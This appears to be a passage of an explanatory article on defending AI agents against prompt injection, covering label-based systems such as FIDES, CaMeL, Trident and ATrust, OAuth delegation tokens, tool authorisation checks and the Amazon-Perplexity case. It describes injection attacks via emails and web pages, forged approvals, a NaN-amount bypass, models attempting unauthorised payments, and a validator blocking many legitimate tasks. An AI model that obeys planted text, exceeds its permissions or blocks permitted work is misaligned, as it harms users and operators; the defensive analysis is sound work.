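An exact-address check would have interrupted the harmless order-number request, but this rule allows it. The rule is too strict in the last row, because the employee asked for the summary to go to her manager and is presumably entitled to share it. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a looser rule for tools that send data, which requires only one of the two conditions. A request free of untrusted influence may send data to anyone, and a request that a stranger may have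 influenced can send data only to the data's permitted readers. This allows the summary to reach her manager and still stops the price list. The looser rule gives less protection against ordinary errors, since a model that misunderstands the employee could send her data to the wrong person.

### Keeping the planner away from the email

The rule depends on knowing whether untrusted text caused an action, which is difficult when one model reads everything in a single sequence. The cautious approach is to assume that once a model has read an untrusted email, the email influences everything the model does afterwards. When Costa and colleagues built an agent on that assumption, its completion rate on banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%.

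Willison had suggested a way around this in 2023, called the Dual LLM pattern. One model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text. It passes the text along using a variable name. A second model reads the text but has no tools.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, builds on this pattern. According to *Trident* (2026), which describes a later system, CaMeL's planning model writes a complete program from the user's request before reading any data. A second model extracts what the program needs, and software outside both models checks every call against rules about where the call's data came from. For the employee, the program might search for the week's supplier emails, have the second model summarise them and show her the result. The stranger's email could make the summary wrong, but it could not add a step to the program.

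Microsoft's FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built the same year, plans one step at a time. When a tool returns something less trusted than the conversation so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool without reading it, or ask an isolated model a question about it. It can also open the variable, but FIDES then marks the conversation as untrusted and restricts later actions.

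The isolated model's answer can be limited to yes or no, or to a fixed list. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them requests a meeting. The planner has the isolated model check for a request and reads its yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, the planner has the isolated model extract the date and participants into a variable, then passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it. The planner has received only one bit of information from the emails, which is too little to contain an instruction. A policy can therefore let the planner act on that answer but not on free text from the same emails.

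Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, 152 attacks succeeded against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its rules switched on. The benchmark's automatic scoring had counted three successes against FIDES, but the researchers inspected and rejected them. The table gives the percentage of tasks each agent completed when nobody attacked it.

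| Setting | No defence | Labels, one model | FIDES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

On average across the settings, FIDES's task completion rate was about 8 percentage points higher than that of the simpler agent with labels, but 34 points lower than that of the undefended agent. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's lead over the simpler agent grew to 16 points. The zero in the security results is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a company labelling its own data would have no list of attacked fields.

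Kolluri and colleagues, also mostly at Microsoft, say that CaMeL and FIDES reduce task completion by up to 30%. They consider the usual comparison unfair, because real products often ask a person before any consequential action, while benchmarks let the undefended agent act freely. They propose counting how many tasks an agent completes with at most *k* human approvals. By that measure, even simple labels reduced the number of approvals by a factor of up to 1.5 with no loss of completed tasks.

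Their own agent, Prudentia, extends FIDES by giving the planner the rules in advance so it can avoid breaking them. It completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any approvals. It can also ask the user to vouch for a whole document. If a colleague's email lists ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. But if the user misses an eleventh job planted by an attacker, that approval covers it too.

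### Labels inside a web page

Emails are fairly easy to label because they come with senders and recipients. Web pages are harder. A shop's page may combine the shop's own text, a stranger's review and the user's saved card number, all from one origin. SPIDES, the browser system from Zverev and colleagues, asks website operators to label the parts of each page. The user keeps a list of the sites whose operators she trusts to do this, and SPIDES treats content from any other site as untrusted and public.

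On the shop's page, the agent's model would receive the product's name and price, with variables in place of the review and the card number. If the agent opens the card number's variable, the review stays hidden, and SPIDES limits the readers of the whole conversation to the user and the shop.

The software then checks each browser action. Clicking, opening an address or submitting a form on a trusted site might use the user's account, so SPIDES allows it only if no untrusted text has influenced the action or the data it sends. Typing without submitting, or acting on a site that isn't on the user's list, has to meet only one of the two conditions, as in the looser rule. SPIDES always blocks the agent from running its own code in a page, because nobody can predict what the code will do. It asks the user about other actions that break the rules.

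Zverev and colleagues tested SPIDES with five recent models on 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. No attack succeeded, and SPIDES completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of the tasks, depending on the model. With GPT-5.6 Sol, its completion rate was about five percentage points lower than an undefended agent's. With Claude Opus 5.5, it was about nine points higher, partly because the model's safety filters sometimes stopped the undefended agent from handling login details and phishing messages that SPIDES withheld from the model. SPIDES roughly doubled the estimated cost, to between $0.37 and $1.42 per task.

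These results assume correct labels and a user who never approves a harmful request. Sites don't publish such labels today. If an operator mistakenly marks a customer review as trusted, SPIDES shows it to the planner. Zverev and colleagues compare labelling to adding accessibility information, which many operators already do. But most websites still don't have a content security policy, and labelling every element of a changing page is more work than writing one list.

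### When the email has to decide the next step

Suppose a user's manager forwards her a caterer's email containing an invoice and several requests, and she tells her agent to handle it and pay from the team account. Nobody can write the full plan before reading the email, but an agent that reads it directly might also act on a planted line giving new bank details.

*Trident* uses this example to introduce a system with three models. A planning model chooses actions without reading untrusted text. A data model reads the text but has no permissions. A policy model writes rules for the task based on the user's request and an administrator's standing rules. It finishes before either of the other models receives anything from the email. Ordinary software called a reference monitor checks every output.

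The planner learns about the email by asking questions that have a fixed set of answers. The monitor counts the information each answer can carry, which is log₂ *n* bits for a question with *n* possible answers. Whether the email contains an invoice counts as 1 bit, and which of three approved suppliers sent it counts as log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. Together these answers have six possible combinations, so an attacker who controls the whole email can steer the planner in at most six ways at that point. The amount and the text of a reply stay in variables that the planner cannot read.

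The administrator can set a budget of *β* bits for answers and another of *σ* bits for signals such as whether a call succeeded. Everything the attacker might write can then produce at most

2^(*β* + *σ*)

different sequences of visible actions, if everything else stays the same. Trident's developers proved this and checked the proof with the proof assistant Lean. But the bound grows very quickly. In their tests, the median run used 19 to 26 bits for answers and 5 to 10 for signals, and even 24 bits in total allow nearly 17 million sequences. They had also set the budgets too high to stop any run, so the good results below come from hiding the text, the rules on actions and the user's review.

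The rules on actions directly address the planted bank details. In the example, the administrator allows one payment of at most $5,000 to an account in the company's supplier records. The email can still influence which approved supplier gets paid, but the monitor refuses a payment to an account number written in the email because it breaks the rule, and it does so without asking the user.

Only 20 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks depend on what the agent reads, so Trident's developers built ReplanInject, where 43 of the 45 tasks have plans that depend partly on what the agent reads. The table shows results under attack with two older models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, assuming the user approves every request.

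| Defence | Tasks completed, GPT-4.1 | Tasks completed, Sonnet 4.5 | Successful attacks, GPT-4.1 | Successful attacks, Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 58.9% | 68.1% | 12.9% |
| CaMeL | 9.8% | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| FIDES without approvals | 5.1% | 3.3% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 75.2% | 6.5% | 6.0% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 64.4% | 4.1% | 3.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were very safe but could do almost none of this work. In 574 of CaMeL's 1,215 runs with GPT-4.1, its rules blocked a harmless call because it depended on untrusted data. FIDES with approvals did better than Trident with Sonnet 4.5 but asked the user more often. If the user could approve only one request per task, Trident was slightly ahead, at 57.3% to 54.7%. When the user rejected every request that showed the attacker's action, no attack on Trident succeeded in this benchmark.

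The developers chose older models because the newest ones resist this kind of attack and would have shown little difference between defences. A company already using a highly resistant model therefore benefits less than the table suggests. Each ReplanInject task cost $0.10 to $0.24 with Trident, compared with at most about $0.05 without a defence.

Trident also performed poorly when the actions to take depended on an email's contents. Across four models, it completed only 22.0% to 41.4% of such tasks under attack. In three tasks, the user told the agent little more than to follow the instructions in an email. When the user also approved every request, 13.9% to 27.8% of attacks succeeded. In these tasks, a planted request looks much like the real ones, and the user's instruction covers both.

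### Training a model to decide what to trust

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) starts by trusting only the user's request. Each time a tool returns something, a small trained model divides the text into pieces and marks each one as related or unrelated to the task. ATrust adds the related pieces to what it trusts and uses the enlarged set to judge the next result. For example, an agent paying a bill could accept a website's instructions for finding the amount, while ATrust discards an unrelated demand for a password.

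On AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 long tasks where outside text often contains instructions the agent needs, ATrust cut the share of attacks that succeeded against GPT-4o from 37.80% to 4.37%. The share of tasks completed under attack rose from 55.52% to 61.13%. CaMeL completed none of the tasks in ordinary runs with any of the five models tested. Letting the trusted set grow also improved security. When Zhang and Lu limited the set to the user's request, with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from 3.61% to 14.04%.

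But relevance is a poor guide to whether data can be trusted. New bank details in a supplier's invoice are relevant to paying it, whether the supplier or a thief wrote them. Zhang and Lu expected planted instructions to depart from the user's purpose. They often do, but a careful attacker would try to write instructions that stay close to that purpose.

Zhang and Lu also tested two attacks designed with ATrust in mind. An automated search for better wording raised the attack success rate from 3.61% to 8.26%, and adding a sentence saying the text was trustworthy raised it to 12.11%. Both figures are far below the 50.19% for the undefended agent, but the effect of one false assurance shows that ATrust makes the same kind of judgement as the model it protects. They trained ATrust on only 1,030 examples and suggest adding attacks to the training data.

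### A guarantee and a success rate

ATrust's protection is measured as a rate, which may change when attackers change their wording. The other systems enforce rules in ordinary software, so the rules apply even if an attacker completely controls what a model writes after reading the email.

| System | Who plans | Who reads untrusted text | What software outside the models enforces |
|---|---|---|---|
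| CaMeL | A model that writes the whole program in advance | A second model without tools | Rules on the data that enters each call |
| FIDES | A model that sees variable names | An isolated model, or the planner if it opens a variable | Source and reader labels before each tool call |
| SPIDES | A model that sees pages with parts hidden | An isolated model, or the planner if it opens a variable | Labels from website operators before each browser action |
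| Trident | A model that sees fixed-choice answers | A model without permissions | Administrator's rules, task rules and limits on influence |
| ATrust | The ordinary agent | A trained model that passes on related text | No fixed rule on actions |

Trident's proof shows that every action the agent carries out obeys the administrator's rules, assuming that tools report the source of their data correctly. The rules themselves may still have gaps. In AgentDojo, the monitor worked as proved, but one attack out of 909 succeeded with one of the four models because the developers' own rules let any Slack task open a web page without approval.

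Approvals create a larger exception, because FIDES's guarantee doesn't cover a rule-breaking action that the user approved. With approvals switched on, its planner read free text derived from untrusted data in 73% of ReplanInject runs with GPT-4.1 and 90% with Sonnet 4.5, which left the user as the only protection. Trident still applies the administrator's rules to an approved action, so a tired user can't authorise a payment to an unknown account. Trident's design seems better for irreversible actions.

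### Labels that spread and rules to write

Combining data can only make its labels stricter. After the assistant has summarised emails from several suppliers, only the employee is allowed to read the summary or anything the assistant makes from it. She might therefore be the only person allowed to read a quarterly report built from such summaries. Computer scientists call this label creep. It is worse for an agent than for an ordinary program, because every decision the agent makes may depend on everything it has read.

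FIDES and SPIDES delay the problem by keeping data in variables until the planner needs it. Costa and colleagues also mention a method that finds which earlier messages influenced an answer, rewrites the answer using only those messages, and gives it only their labels. Trident relies on its bit budgets instead of passing labels through the planner's decisions, which is a large part of why it can keep working after reading an email.

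Starting a new session clears the conversation, but an attacker's text could return in a file that an earlier session saved. Trident therefore treats anything an agent wrote in an earlier task as untrusted. If the employee's assistant had saved its summary to the wiki, a later session would still treat the stranger's sentence as untrusted.

Somebody also has to write the rules, and Trident's developers wrote the administrator's rules for their benchmarks by hand. When they used generic rules instead, which allowed all reading and restricted all writing, the share of attacked tasks that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 54.2% to 52.5%, and successful attacks rose from 4.1% to 5.8% if the user approved everything. A company could probably start with generic rules and add specific ones for payments and other serious actions. It would still need to keep its supplier records accurate, because the rule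 about bank accounts depends on them.

### Harm within the rules

The employee's summary can be wrong without breaking any rule. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the isolated model produce an empty summary. The stranger could also make the summary say that a delivery is on time or that a competitor's parts are faulty. The software would correctly record that the text is untrusted but still show it to her, because she asked for the summary.

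False information can also influence actions. SPIDES's developers tested an earlier defence that hides outsiders' text but lets the planner see short answers about it. Planted instructions never succeeded, but attacks that supplied false data succeeded 43.3% to 63.3% of the time. SPIDES stopped these by restricting what the agent could do after it had seen the data. In Trident's catering example, the amount to pay comes from the email because no trusted record contains it. An invoice inflated to $4,900 would therefore pass if the money went to an approved supplier. The $5,000 limit caps the loss from that payment but doesn't prevent it.

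An agent's choices can also reveal private data that it never sends. *Trident* gives the example of an agent that accepts an invitation, which shows the organiser that the user is free at that time. FIDES's guarantee covers data that the agent copies into a message, but not what an observer can infer from its actions. Costa and colleagues considered a stronger guarantee that would cover both, but it would forbid almost any action visible to outsiders once the agent had read something private, including answering an invitation after reading the user's calendar.

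## Whose identity and permission should an agent carry?

Labels that specify who may read a piece of data are useful only if the software can identify who is requesting it. An agent makes the requester ambiguous, because every request involves both the user who set the task and the program that carried it out. Developers deal with this by letting the agent use the user's login, giving it its own account, or having it present a token that names both the user and the agent.

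An agent in a browser usually uses the user's existing login. An employee's webmail service receives the same cookie whether she or her agent clicks, so it can identify the account but often can't detect that an agent is using it. Amazon alleges that Comet, the browser made by the AI company Perplexity, sent the same user-agent string as Google Chrome, according to PPC Land. A browser sends this text to identify itself, but its maker can set the text to anything.

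Companies may prefer to give an agent its own account when it serves many people. The employee's company might set up one account for the assistant and let it read every department's purchasing records. The records system can then identify the agent's requests, and an administrator can shut the agent out without affecting anyone's login. But, as with Hardy's compiler, the system can't identify the person the agent is working for. If a trainee asks for another department's contract prices, the agent's account has permission to read them, and only the model's judgement prevents a leak.

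| Arrangement | Can the receiving system identify the user? | Can it identify the agent? | What limits the request | How to stop the agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's own login | Yes | Often not | Whatever the user may do | End the user's session |
| Agent's own broad account | Only if the agent reports it | Yes | Whatever any of its users might need | Disable the account for everyone |
| Token naming both | Yes | Yes | What the token permits | Revoke that token |

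### One delegation, step by step

The third arrangement usually relies on OAuth, the standard that lets one service use an account at another without having the password. Suppose the employee asks her assistant when order 20731 will arrive, and the delivery date is in the company's order system.

1. When she first sets up the assistant, it sends her browser to the company's login service. She signs in there and sees what access the assistant wants.
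2. If she agrees, the login service sends her browser back to the assistant with a short-lived code. The assistant's software trades this code, along with proof of its own identity, for a token.
3. To answer her question, the software trades that token for a narrower one, which works only for the order system.
4. The software attaches the narrower token to its request. The order system checks the login service's signature and each field of the token, then answers or refuses.

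The narrower token might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `iss` | Company login service | Who issued the token |
| `sub` | Employee 4417 | Whose authority it carries |
| `act` | Supplier assistant | Who is using that authority |
| `aud` | Order system | Which service should accept it |
| `scope` | `orders.read` | Reading is allowed and changing is not |
| `authorization_details` | Order 20731 | Which order |
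| `exp` | Friday, 14:10 | When it expires, five minutes after issue |

If the stranger's email leads the assistant to request a change of delivery address, the order system refuses because the scope covers only reading. It also refuses requests for any other order, and the payroll system rejects the token. OAuth permits tokens this narrow but doesn't require them. It has no standard field for the task itself, so this token can only approximate the task by naming one order.

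Someone has to decide how narrow each token should be. Here, the order number came from the employee's own request. If the model had chosen it after reading the stranger's email, the stranger could have influenced which order the token covered.

Even a correctly scoped token lets a misled agent do anything the token permits. The assistant has permission to read order 20731, so the order system will answer its request regardless of what prompted it. If the user wants the assistant to move the delivery, she has to let it change the order, and a planted sentence could then lead it to choose the wrong date.

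Two valid tokens can also allow a leak when one agent holds both. In *AI Security*, Kolhe (2026) imagines an agent with separate tokens for two sales systems. The agent reads an instruction planted in one system and follows it by sending out records from the other. Kolhe, who leads product strategy for AI agents at the identity company Okta, wants tokens that identify both the user and the agent. Such tokens would make the leak easier to investigate but wouldn't stop it, because both would name the right user and agent.

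### Having a tool and being allowed to use it

A token's limits matter only if something checks them. Many agents call tools inside a company's own application, which may hold one powerful key for all its users. The application then has to decide what each user is allowed to do.

In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (June 2026), Mellafe Zuvic audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents to find out whether they authorise each call by default. Per-call authorisation determines whether a particular call is allowed, given its values and the user it is for. Developers often confuse this with capability gating, which determines which tools an agent has. For example, giving a shop's support agent a refund tool doesn't determine whether it may refund $900 to an account that nobody at the shop has seen before.

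All three toolkits had capability gating, and none had per-call authorisation by default. LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex run the tool the model named with the values it supplied. LangChain usually checks the format of those values first, but an attacker's account number would pass that check. The Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payments company Stripe, can restrict an agent to certain actions, and Stripe's keys can be restricted too. Within those limits, the toolkit's public code passes on whatever amount and customer the model wrote.

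Developers can add their own checks or require a person's approval, so Mellafe Zuvic treats the gap as a design choice that leaves responsibility with the developer rather than a vulnerability in the toolkits. The audit didn't cover Stripe's remote service, which may perform more checks.

Mellafe Zuvic demonstrated the gap by building a simulated shop with a tool for changing the bank account that receives the shop's income. The test used a fixed, unauthorised call in place of a model's output, so it measured only the toolkit's behaviour. LangChain ran the call and the account changed. A similar test on LlamaIndex had the same result.

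Mellafe Zuvic then put a program called ScopeGate between the model and the tool. ScopeGate checks the tool and its values against rules the shop's operator wrote in advance, including a list of verified accounts and a maximum payment. It refuses anything the rules don't allow. It refused the same call because the new account wasn't on the list.

ScopeGate also refused all 48 unauthorised calls in a prepared set. A model acting as an attacker then made 29 more unauthorised attempts, using ScopeGate's reasons for each refusal to revise its next attempt, and none got through. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls. These results mostly confirm that a lookup refuses what isn't on its list, and ten harmless calls are too few to show how often ScopeGate would interrupt real work. An earlier version had let through a payment whose amount was a special value meaning "not a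 number", because the check only tested whether the amount was above the limit. The repaired version requires an ordinary number within the permitted range.

The list has to be kept outside the model's control, unlike the one in TicketOracle's prompt. The published rules don't depend on which user the agent is working for, so a company whose employees have different permissions would need to load different rules for each employee.

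How much this matters depends partly on the model. In a related test of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic found that 12 cheaper models attempted the unauthorised action 60.3% of the time on average, compared with 18.9% for 15 flagship models. The tests had no real consequences, and rates varied widely within each group. A preview of Gemini 3.1 Pro never attempted the action, but Gemini 3.1 Pro was by far the most easily misled model in Guo and colleagues' coding tests, so a company that chooses a model based on one injection test could easily misjudge it.

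### When one agent vouches for another

Some systems divide a task among several agents. The employee's assistant might pass a purchase to a second agent that checks it and a third that places the order. If the third agent accepts the message "approved" without verifying it, anyone who can insert that message into the chain can place an order.

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) tested a chain like this in September. They ran a set of 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, through it three times. Ordinary software gave each task to a Researcher, which retrieved documents. A Validator judged whether the proposed action was acceptable, and an Executor carried it out on a database of email records. The Researcher and Validator both used the model Gemma 4 31B.

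In one attack, the Validator was replaced with code that forged its approval, and the Executor carried out every unsafe task. When independent authorisation was required before any action, the Executor carried out none of them, although the Validator was still compromised.

The authorisation had two parts, a signed, single-use token tied to the task and a policy check that compared the proposed action and the records it would affect with written rules. Safin and colleagues tested each part alone against an attacker who had the signing key. The policy check stopped every unsafe action, but the token stopped none because the attacker could sign a forged approval. As they put it, "a signature authorizes provenance, not permission". They didn't test an attacker without the key, against whom the token should help.

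The first version of the policy came from the same answers used to score the test, so its perfect result was guaranteed. When the experiment was repeated, a separate policy with no access to those answers also stopped everything. That is better evidence, though the same team wrote both the policy and the tasks.

Their other attack put a forged approval in a document that the Researcher retrieved. No unsafe action resulted, even with authorisation switched off, because the Validator flagged the claim as suspicious. But the Validator was so strict that it also blocked 59.3% of the legitimate tasks with authorisation off and 49.1% with it on, a difference that could be due to chance.

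The researchers then added a step in which a model removed any claim of prior approval before the Validator read the text. With this step, the Validator blocked only 7.4% of legitimate tasks. It approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, but the authorisation stopped those. The forged approval was blatant, so the result doesn't show how the Validator would respond to a believable one. The policy check should work equally well in either case because it never reads the document.

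An agent can also pass along too much authority without forgery. If the employee's assistant gives its token to a tool, and the tool forwards that token to another service, the second service can't distinguish the tool from the assistant. The authorisation rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) have forbidden this since 2025. A tool server must reject any token that wasn't issued for it, a check that the `aud` field makes possible in the order example. It also needs a separate token to call another service.

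OAuth's token-exchange standard, published in 2020, can record the whole chain by nesting one `act` field inside another. A service could then see that the purchasing agent was acting for the assistant, which was acting for the employee. But under the standard, services should base access decisions only on the user and the latest agent. An investigator can use the earlier links to trace the chain afterwards, but an untrustworthy agent among them doesn't by itself cause a service to refuse the request.

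### How far the standards have come

Most of the components needed for delegation existed before AI agents did. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, published by Tobin South and colleagues in January 2025, proposes a way to combine them. The design uses one token to identify the user, another to identify the agent, and a third to delegate specified powers from the user to the agent. The paper also suggests that people describe the limits in ordinary language, which software would translate into precise rules that a person could inspect. This would be convenient, but a mistake in the translation would produce a valid token with the wrong permissions.

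South went on to edit a paper on identity for AI agents, published in October 2025 by the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used standard for signing in. The paper is more cautious about what is ready. Existing standards work reasonably well when one organisation controls the agent and the services it uses, but less well when agents work across organisations, run for a long time without the user, or create further agents.

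In March 2026, Kolhe described much the same gaps. Limits such as "read-only" often disappear when a token crosses into another organisation's systems, and the method Kolhe cites for preserving them was still an internet draft. There was also no standard way for one organisation to warn others that a token had been stolen. In the Salesloft Drift theft, Cloudflare, one of the affected companies, heard about the breach three days after Drift revoked its credentials. A shared warning system would have told Cloudflare sooner, but the theft was already over, and preventing it would have required somebody to detect the stolen tokens earlier.

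In February 2026, NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper and asked for comments on a possible project to demonstrate how companies could identify agents, limit their access and record what they do. The paper lists OAuth and MCP among the standards the project could build on. It proposes practical guidance and imposes no rules.

So a company can already issue the order token from the example for its own systems. Using it on an outside website is harder, because the site's operator has to agree to accept the token and may not want agents at all.

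### Does a website have to let the agent in?

Amazon and Perplexity have been arguing in court since November 2025 about whose permission an agent needs. Perplexity's Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop in a customer's Amazon account with the customer's permission but without Amazon's.

Amazon argues that outside companies that make purchases for customers should operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part (Insurance Journal, *Amazon Sues Perplexity Over 'Agentic' Shopping Tool*, 2025). In its cease-and-desist letter, Amazon (2025) accused Perplexity of interfering with Amazon's efforts to manage security risks by hiding its Comet agent. The letter cited reports that Comet was vulnerable to prompt injection. Amazon also complained that the agent gave customers a worse shopping experience.

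Perplexity replied that its users were the ones visiting Amazon and were entitled to choose their own tools. It compared the assistant to a browser that fills in an address at checkout. It also argued that Amazon was protecting its advertising, which an agent can skip. According to PPC Land (2026), Perplexity warned in its appeal that Amazon's reading of the law would let internet platforms use criminal statutes to block competing technology.

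A customer can accept a risk to her own account, but she can't vouch for every stranger whose text the agent might read. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software is placing orders. It also sells advertising and has its own shopping assistant, so it has commercial reasons to keep rival agents out even if they are safe.

On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney barred Perplexity from using AI agents to access Amazon's systems. She found "strong evidence" that Perplexity had broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and California's equivalent. Jones Day (2026) explains that she relied on an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, and on the fact that Perplexity had continued after Amazon told it to stop. According to FindLaw, she did not treat the users' permission as authorisation from Amazon. The appeals court paused the order later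 that month.

At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung raised the possibility that "the user is giving the key to Perplexity", which then enters Amazon's computers, as quoted by Stockopedia. But on 4 August the appeals court cancelled the order, ruling that Amazon was unlikely to succeed because the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The law applies to whoever accesses a computer without authorisation, and the court wrote that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The claim under California's law failed for the same reason.

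The decision depended on how Comet works. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's computer and contacts Amazon from there. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The court held that this exchange alone did not count as entering Amazon's servers. A court might treat an agent differently if it ran in its maker's data centre and contacted Amazon from there.

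The court was also concerned that Amazon's reading could make ordinary users criminally liable for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). But it kept the ruling narrow, writing that "we do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" and leaving open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws. It didn't consider who is accessing a site when a stranger's text has misled the agent.

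Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court refused and left the August ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling doesn't oblige Amazon to admit agents. In a footnote, the court says that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service for users. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon began blocking Muse, Meta's new assistant, on 20 September, with a notice that an unauthorised agent violates conditions its customers have accepted. The next day Amazon filed an amended complaint against Perplexity, in which it relies on contract law and accuses the company of misleading the appeals court.

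Amazon says Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to capture customers' login details. Meta had already said Muse can use stored passwords without seeing them. Both statements could be true if the software around the model holds the passwords.

Customers may not welcome this shift to contract law. If the user is the one accessing the site, she may also be the one breaking its terms. Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law and commented on McCarthy's article, asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against users themselves.

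A token that names the agent would answer Amazon's complaint about secrecy, but Amazon would have to agree to accept it. Websites already have a simpler way to turn away automated visitors, a file called robots.txt that lists which ones may visit. Manic (2026), in *Amazon Blocked Meta's Muse, And Robots.txt Had Nothing To Say*, notes that the file was no use against Muse because Muse gave no name to list. An agent that identifies itself is easier to hold responsible but also easier to exclude. Until websites admit agents that identify themselves, companies that make agents have a good reason to keep using the customer's own login.
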